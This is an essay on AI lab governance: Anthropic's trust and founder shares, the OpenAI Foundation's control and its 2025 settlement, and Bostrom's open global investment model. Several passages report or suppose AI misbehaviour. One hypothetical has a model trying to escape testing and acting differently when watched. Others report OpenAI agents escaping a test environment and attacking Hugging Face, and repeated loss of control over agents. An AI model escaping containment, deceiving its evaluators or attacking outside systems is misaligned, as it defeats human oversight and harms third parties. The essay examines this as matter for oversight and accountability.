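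The trust is not publicly known to have opposed management, removed a director or stopped a release. This may mean that the trustees are passive or that managers already take their views into account. The dispute with the Pentagon doesn't show which, because Anthropic's managers themselves chose to keep the restrictions on Claude. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. A better test of the trust would be a case in which managers wanted the profitable option and the trustees didn't.

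### Governance experts or safety experts

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership partly supports his view. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, but both had left by April 2024. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led a foreign policy think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, has also joined.

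A defender could say these people suit the job, because trustees choose directors and don't design safety tests. A former judge knows how to handle conflicts of interest, and a former central banker has made unpopular decisions under political pressure. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which could include independent technical advice.

But the trustees may need technical judgement to know when to act. Suppose the company's staff report that a new model tried to escape its test environment in three of 10,000 trials, and they think a fault in the test caused the attempts. A trustee with experience in AI safety might ask for the records and notice that the model behaved differently when it seemed to detect that it was being observed. A trustee without that experience would probably have to accept the staff's explanation or pay someone else to check it. The directors are no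 better equipped to judge, since the trust's three directors in office in October came from entertainment, pharmaceuticals, and government and finance.

### The founders' motives

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the founders do. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with about $4.6 billion at the value on the first day of trading. A founder who gives away shares may also keep the votes. Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo. Even a founder who had given away everything might want Anthropic to beat its rivals, or might trust their own judgement too much.

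The case for the founders' power is that they are more committed to the mission than public investors are. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that the arrangement spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's flotation concentrated it in Elon Musk. Spreading power is an advantage, but the seven have worked together for years and two are siblings, so they may often make the same mistakes.

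The Standard reports that the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left, and that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term. Investors would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Future trustees, chosen by today's trustees or their successors, would then have more power than the trust has ever had, and would face much less opposition on the board if they used it badly.

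## The charity that controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, plays the role at OpenAI that the trust plays at Anthropic. Unlike the trust, it owns a large share of the company's stock and answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### How a charity differs from a purpose trust

A charity has directors but no owners. The directors must use its assets for a stated purpose and can't distribute any surplus to themselves or anyone else as profit. They may sell the charity's property to a private buyer, but only at a fair price, and they must use the proceeds for the same purpose. If a charity sold a laboratory worth $100 billion to its directors' friends for $60 billion, the state could sue to recover the difference.

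Members of the public usually can't bring such a case, so the attorney general does it for them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a law that makes him responsible for supervising charities, including those from other states, and protecting their assets. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A purpose trust that isn't charitable usually has no such official to enforce it.

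California's attorney general holds no shares in OpenAI, but he isn't an impartial guardian of humanity either. Californians elect him, and the first promise OpenAI makes in its agreement with him is to keep its headquarters in California. The state also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

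OpenAI's structure has gone through five stages, one of which never took effect:

| Stage | Stated purpose | Residual control |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit laboratory, 2015 | AI research for the public's benefit, without private gain | The nonprofit's board holds all of it |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Formally unchanged |
| Dismissal and return of the chief executive, 2023 | Unchanged | The board keeps it on paper but loses to staff, investors and Microsoft |
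| Plan of December 2024 | A public benefit for the company; health, education and science for the nonprofit | The nonprofit would have lost it to the company's shareholders and directors |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | AGI that benefits all of humanity, for both the charity and the company | The charity keeps it through a special class of stock |

### From donors to investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Donors pledged $1 billion but gave a little over $130 million. The board answered to no investors, and nobody had a right to profits.

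In 2019 the nonprofit created a company that could offer investors a capped return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board still controlled the company.

The board kept all its legal power, but it now depended on employees and Microsoft, who could make its decisions difficult to carry out. Employees held stakes that would lose value if the board slowed the company down. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, and also supplied OpenAI's computing power.

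### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. Investors had no seats on the board, and the company's documents put the mission ahead of profit.

But the board couldn't make OpenAI's employees stay. Microsoft, which heard about the decision only minutes before the public did, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Their departure would have left the directors in control of a company with hardly any researchers. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's existing models and owned the data centres that ran them, so it could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit.

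Employees had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee expected to receive $2 million from the sale and thought it was 90% likely if Altman returned but 20% likely if he didn't. His return would be worth $1.4 million to her on average, and Microsoft's offer meant she risked little by threatening to leave. She might also have admired Altman or disliked the board's secrecy. And once most of her colleagues had signed, she risked being left with few coworkers if she stayed.

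After Altman's return, three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had won some concessions from Altman, who stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an outside investigation. The investigators found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct hadn't required them to dismiss him.

The directors also made mistakes that had little to do with OpenAI's structure. They had no permanent successor ready and never gave employees a detailed explanation. A better-prepared board might have kept enough researchers to survive, but it would still have faced employees with a great deal of money at stake and a partner able to hire them all.

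A board's right to dismiss a chief executive is worth only as much as the company that would remain afterwards. Hart's coal mine has the same weakness if nobody can replace its manager. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, goes further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal rights.

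### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit shares in a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have pursued "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Because of that description, Not For Private Gain questioned whether the nonprofit would even keep the same mission.

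Investors had pressed for a new structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank in 2025 could shrink by half if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. Musk, who by then ran a rival AI company, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The board refused, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to claim that the nonprofit's control was worth little.

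Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, started a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. The next month OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. OpenAI still defended its charitable record in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

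Employees and investors couldn't defeat the attorneys general by threatening to leave, as they had defeated the board in 2023. OpenAI needed the attorneys general to consent to, or at least not oppose, a deal that its investors wanted.

### The terms of October 2025

The Foundation kept its power over the company's board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell most of the business or create new stock that carries votes for directors. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

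In exchange, the caps on investors' returns disappeared. Suppose that under the old rules investors and employees could together have taken the first $1 trillion of the company's value. If OpenAI became worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing, while a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The stake is better for the nonprofit if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit can also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. But it gave up the most in the case the caps were designed for, in which AGI makes its owners extraordinarily rich.

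The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair attends the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Much depends on what counts as a safety decision, and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation. Cutting two weeks of testing clearly counts, but borrowing $50 billion for data centres may not, although the debt would make every later delay more expensive.

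The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation has to give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special stock. The notice doesn't let him veto the decision, so he would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The agreement doesn't stop the Foundation's board from giving up the stock altogether.

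Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. It kept rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI therefore depends less on one supplier than it did in 2023. But Amazon and Nvidia, which sell it computing services and chips, have since committed $50 billion and $30 billion to the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). A future board that wanted to slow OpenAI down would have to deal with more investors who are also suppliers.

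### The Foundation's first year in control

When the settlement was announced, a critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. There is now some evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomes this in its *Update* (2026) but notes that nobody has published the details. If each delay lasted only a few days, the company had little reason to resist. A six-month delay to its main product would be a better test.

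In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. These look like safety decisions, on which only the mission should have counted. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents.

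The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own. But the 2025 agreement requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board make the final decision if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, the reason is more likely neglect than a lack of power. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety".

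The Foundation's grants have been small for its size. It is now America's largest charity, with $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of the $167 billion.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they would have to supervise. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, lists 11 Foundation directors, of whom only Kolter and Paul Christiano aren't on the company's board. Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined in September 2026. If removing the company's directors takes a simple majority of six, at least four votes would have to come from members of the company's board.

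The website also alleges self-dealing. It says Altman has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, and that he and two colleagues hold shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract about two months after the settlement. These are serious conflicts of interest, but without evidence that a rival offered better terms, they don't prove capture by insiders.

It also charges that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission summary in OpenAI's tax filings, but the 2025 agreement preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the text that binds its directors. The change to the tax filings is a warning sign of drift, though a weaker one than a change to the certificate would have been.

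### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had betrayed the charity he helped fund. He wanted up to $134 billion returned and Altman removed, and later also sought to reverse the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

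The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out. The verdict is therefore no evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. Musk was also poorly suited to represent the public, because a victory would have severely damaged one of his main competitors.

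On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the problem and that it had published a detailed technical report. No court has tested the allegations yet.

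The lawsuit is some evidence that OpenAI has not captured its supervisor through its economic importance. But Bonta could bring the same claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's unfair competition law, against a company with ordinary owners. Florida's attorney general also named the Foundation as a defendant in a separate suit in June. Any money either state wins from the Foundation will come from assets dedicated to humanity.

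### Amoral drift

Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies shed their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares in a clean company, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $5 more per share than the shares are worth. She would gain $500 by selling. She would give up $2,000 to prevent the pollution, but if her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she counts her responsibility for it as a loss of only 20 cents. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. Managers who foresee this may start polluting first to keep their jobs.

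Hart and Zingales suggest protecting a company with charter rules, unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, and no bidder could have bought control on the stock market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this kind of protection restrains the wrong people. It blames "superstakeholders", such as employees and cloud suppliers, who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company can't easily replace. This account explains Altman's return better than the original theory does. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to change how the company pays its researchers and where it gets its computing power.

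Stronger guardians could create other problems. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise both OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed people decide how much of investors' profit to sacrifice. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the only earlier example of this arrangement was at Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A single ice cream company is weak evidence about how to control AGI, but the objection to self-appointment is fair, since neither users nor the wider public choose the Foundation's directors.

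### Whether the mission needs the money

OpenAI's main defence is that it can't pursue its mission without enormous amounts of capital. At Musk's trial, its lawyers said it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The company lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). All the donations it received as a nonprofit would have covered little more than a day of those losses.

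This argument is strong if the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI itself. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping that project. A smaller OpenAI could have tested other companies' models or advised governments. OpenAI's leaders could reply that only a frontier laboratory has the knowledge and influence to make AGI safe, and that less careful companies would have filled the gap.

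The need for capital also doesn't justify every change. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 while the Foundation could still replace every director, so it evidently didn't need to end the charity's control to raise money. It may have needed to remove the caps on profit. Investors may also have tolerated the charity's control because they expected the charity to back down again, as it did in 2023.

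The 2019 and 2025 changes were decided openly, so they aren't drift in the strict sense. The 2023 events look more like capture by insiders and a supplier, though most employees probably wanted their chief executive back rather than a different mission. The 2024 plan fits capture better, because investors had written their demands for restructuring into contracts. Since 2025 the charity has left powers unused, which looks mostly like neglect.

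Minutes of board meetings would help test OpenAI's defence. It would be much stronger if the directors compared a slower, cheaper strategy with the one they chose and explained why the slower one would serve humanity less well, and weaker if they considered only how to satisfy investors. The safety committee's records could show how much revenue its two delays put at risk and how often it backed down when more revenue was at stake.

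OpenAI's plans for a stock market flotation also provide some evidence. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially with the American market regulator (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman postponed the flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions", and its executives now point to 2027. A company faithful to its mission might do this, but the sacrifice was modest, because OpenAI was already discussing a private funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

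If OpenAI went public, the Foundation's special stock would protect the company from the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's theory. The Foundation would still be exposed to pressure from employees, who could see their shares fall within minutes of a safety decision. In May 2026 a coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets and review its board before OpenAI goes public, according to the Economic Security Project. He will have more influence before the shares go on sale than afterwards, when undoing a mistake would also harm thousands of new investors.

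## Widely held private companies as the alternative

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to stop the investors they depend on from taking control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would instead keep private companies in charge of AGI and let far more people invest in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he calls this "basically the status quo", although today's companies fit his model imperfectly. He doesn't claim much confidence in the model and mainly wants people to compare it with the public projects that others propose.

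### Open global investment

The model has five parts:

- AI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world.
- Host governments promise not to seize the companies, and legal and technical obstacles make the promise harder to break.
- The companies strengthen their internal oversight, for example with boards that meet more often and have their own resources.
- The host government sets safety rules or enters a partnership with the companies.
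- States add treaties if they can agree on any.

Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several should develop AGI. If there were only one, the United States could subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. China and other rival states could invest, each up to perhaps 20% of the shares. Charities and state-held funds could buy shares too.

To make seizure harder, the company could put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments a joint kill switch. For example, nine governments could each send the data centres a coded message every week, and the machines would run only if at least four messages arrived. Stopping the company would then require at least six governments to withhold their messages.

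Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 moved the industry only slightly towards this model. The company expected small investors to get up to 20% of the shares on offer, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). That is at most $16 billion of stock, or about 1% of the company at the offer price. The Tech Portal reports that six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time.

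### The comparison with public projects

Bostrom compares his model with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with international ones like CERN and Intelsat. He assesses inclusiveness using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a US project that served them all equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

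Bostrom doesn't calculate a Gini coefficient for an international project. Under MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, eight allies 15%, and the rest of the world up to 33%. If each country shared its part equally among its people, the coefficient would be roughly 0.60. If nobody bought the 23% set aside for sale, the rest of the world would hold only the 10 percentage points reserved for countries in good standing, out of the remaining 77, and the coefficient would be about 0.80. On paper, at least, Bostrom's model therefore looks more inclusive than a national project but less inclusive than MacAskill's plan.

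Bostrom argues that powerful people would have less reason to resist. Today's AI companies would keep their business, taxpayers wouldn't have to fund a laboratory, and foreign elites could profit from an American company instead of racing against it. He accepts that this isn't enough to make rival states abandon their own projects, because China would still fear that Washington might refuse to sell it the most capable systems.

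Practicality may be the best argument for the model. Companies, stock exchanges and courts already exist, whereas a new international laboratory would need a treaty, a budget and a way to keep its secrets. In *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, Algon (2025) estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up and the public projects years. If AGI is three years away and a treaty takes five, the treaty will come too late to govern AGI's development. This advantage mostly disappears if AGI is 20 years away. Algon also rates the public projects as slightly better able to enforce safety standards, though many of the ratings are Algon's own rather than Bostrom's.

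Bostrom argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and foreign governments then have no remedy in American courts. The constitutional right to compensation for seized property, however, also protects foreigners. But compensation doesn't restore control. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux Nation about $100 million for the Black Hills, which the US army had seized in the 1870s in breach of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. Foreign investors who lost their right to vote on how AGI is used might also consider money an inadequate substitute.

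### The double veto

A government that runs its own laboratory can approve a dangerous project alone. In Bostrom's model, the company and its host government would both have to approve it, an arrangement he calls a "dual veto structure".

Suppose a company approves 20% of dangerous releases, and a government approves 20% of the dangerous releases it reviews. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous releases get past both. But if the government relies on the company's tests in half of its reviews, and repeats the company's mistakes in those reviews, the figure rises to 12%.

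Competition also weakens the company's veto. If five companies could each build the same dangerous system, and each had a 20% chance of being willing to release it, the chance that at least one would be willing is about 67%. If the government wrongly approved a fifth of such systems, about 13% would be released. Bostrom recognises that when one company refuses to make a harmful product, another may make it, and that this is a reason to prefer a single company or very few.

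Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow to keep up with AI development, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, or having officials work inside the company. The officials would learn about problems sooner, but they might also come to share the company's assumptions, which would make the two vetoes less independent.

A company's veto is less effective if the government can severely penalize the company for using it, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

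The protections against seizure can also weaken the government's veto. If a company keeps copies of its model weights abroad, the US government can't easily seize them all, but it can't be sure of shutting the model down either. Bostrom presents the two vetoes only as a potential advantage and calls the issue complicated.

### Votes that follow wealth

Wide ownership could still leave a small minority in control. Suppose an AI company is worth $20 trillion, and the richest 10% of the world's eight billion people own 90% of its shares, with the richest 1% alone owning 55%. The company wants to release a model that would raise its share price by 20% but has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster. Each person considers the disaster as bad as losing $500,000, so the risk amounts to an expected loss of $5,000 per person.

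| Group | Share of stock | Holding per person | Gain per person | Gain minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 55% | $137,500 | $27,500 | $22,500 |
| Next 9% | 35% | $9,700 | $1,900 | −$3,100 |
| Everyone else | 10% | $280 | $60 | −$4,900 |

If the people in each group hold equal amounts and vote their own interests, the release wins with 55% of the votes, although it makes 99% of people worse off. With equal ownership, everyone would hold $2,500 of stock, gain $500 from the release and vote against it.

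The example probably exaggerates the conflict, because rich people would pay more to avoid a disaster. The richest group would oppose the release if each member considered the disaster as bad as losing more than $2.75 million. Bostrom expects shareholders in an AGI company to care about much more than profit for this kind of reason. But many dangers would mainly harm other people, such as patients in a hospital that attackers shut down, and shareholders' fear for themselves would do little to prevent those.

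Bostrom replies to the objection about wealth that people in poor countries would have even less influence over an American national project, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. He also compares large fund managers, which vote on behalf of their clients, to elected representatives. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. The comparison is imperfect because investors can move their savings to another fund but can't vote on who runs BlackRock, and people without savings can't do either.

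### Founders and host governments

Founders' shares can leave other shareholders with almost no power. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If every other share had one vote, a founder with just over 0.1% of the stock could outvote everyone else. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed, but he doesn't set a limit on founders' control.

Anthropic's founders already hold just over half of the general vote. On the day the company went public, its chief executive promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep because impatient shareholders can't replace the founders, but the same votes would equally protect a reckless founder.

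When a version of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers raised several related objections. One pointed out that the people who run a company can steer it towards their own interests even when many others own shares, and gave the slant of xAI's Grok as an example. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need to show that the problem is worse in companies. That is a fair demand, but founders with permanent majorities are at least harder to remove than elected politicians.

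Wei Dai, another reader, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that governments shouldn't retroactively confiscate money people earned under the existing rules. They could still tax it more, for instance with an extra 10% on personal incomes above $1 trillion. But taxing a founder's income wouldn't reduce his voting power. A different reader wanted to dilute or redistribute existing shareholders' stakes so that early investors didn't keep control. Bostrom doesn't appear to have answered this in the published discussion.

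Another objection was that no foreign government could trust a promise from the Trump administration. Bostrom pointed to the continuing demand for American assets and the fairly ordinary interest rates on 30-year government bonds. This suggests that investors expect the United States to repay its debts, but it is weak evidence that Washington would leave an AGI company alone. In 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and a senator proposed taking half the stock of every large AI company. Bostrom himself notes that emergency laws let the government freeze foreigners' assets.

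When asked about China, where the state interferes more in companies, Bostrom said that weak property rights make his model less likely to happen there but no less desirable. That answer does little to reassure a foreign investor who must decide today whether to buy shares or support a rival project.

### Dilution or a larger group of insiders

Wide ownership should reduce favouritism towards one person or family. If no shareholder owns more than 1% of a company and every share has one vote, nobody can easily order its chatbot to flatter the owner. But all the shareholders still benefit from higher prices, weaker safety rules and lower taxes on AI profits, and some of the resulting harm falls on people without shares.

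Bostrom relies on this shared interest to protect the company from seizure. He wants political and economic elites to invest so that they will oppose it. The same investors would also have a reason to oppose a safety law that cut the company's value by 10%. One LessWrong reader warned that investing in a leading laboratory is a "huge moral hazard" because criticising it or lobbying for regulation can then cost the investor a lot. Bostrom doesn't appear to have replied to this point.

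Outside critics can have this financial interest too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies going public. This doesn't show that Redwood went easy on OpenAI, but some of the industry's watchdogs may do better financially when its share prices rise.

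Another reader feared that a temporary arrangement would become permanent, because the richest company in history could block later reforms. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence, and expects people to redesign governance afterwards with the help of advanced AI. This expectation doesn't explain why shareholders would then give up their power.

### Regulation without a change of ownership

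Governments can control private companies quite tightly without owning them. Bostrom's example is the American defence industry. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have private shareholders, but the government is the main buyer of their weapons, vets their staff, restricts their exports, places inspectors in their factories and can require them to fill its orders first. The companies have also protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Regulators of AI companies would have similar tools and face similar pressure.

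A government could require safety tests before each AI release, send in outside auditors, limit how fast companies train new models and tax unusually large profits. It could do all this to Wexcombe AI without buying shares or hiring enough researchers to replace the company's own. Bond reported that on the day Anthropic went public, protesters outside its headquarters chanted "Just ask the state to regulate".

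Liability law could change incentives even where regulators don't know which tests to require. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested the formula *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *D* is the damages a company owes, *H* is the harm to its victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI system that improves itself, deceives people or resists its owner's control. Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2. If an AI system caused $50 million of harm and three warning signs contributed, the company would owe $60 million × 2^3, or $480 million. This would give shareholders a financial reason to care about safety. But damages after a catastrophe might exceed the company's assets, so one reader suggested compulsory insurance.

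A listing also forces companies to disclose information. Bostrom mentions disclosure and whistleblower protections as reasons AI companies have avoided going public, but both help outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed its founders' special share in its prospectus.

Regulation works less well when the public wants something that nobody can specify in advance. A law can ban Wexcombe from releasing an untested model, but it can't easily make the company put its best researchers on a disease that mainly affects poor people. The government could pay for that work, although it would depend on a contract with the gaps that Hart describes. Public ownership would let officials decide what to do about those gaps, but they would need the skill and the motive to decide well.

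Regulation also depends on a government willing to use its powers, and Bostrom's model would let the US government stop dangerous development but wouldn't make it do so. A member of the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued on LessWrong for an international halt before anyone builds superintelligence. This would in effect give every nuclear-armed state a veto. Bostrom agreed that his model would be the wrong choice for people who want to stop AGI completely. He thinks developers are more likely to make AGI safe than governments are to shut down its development.
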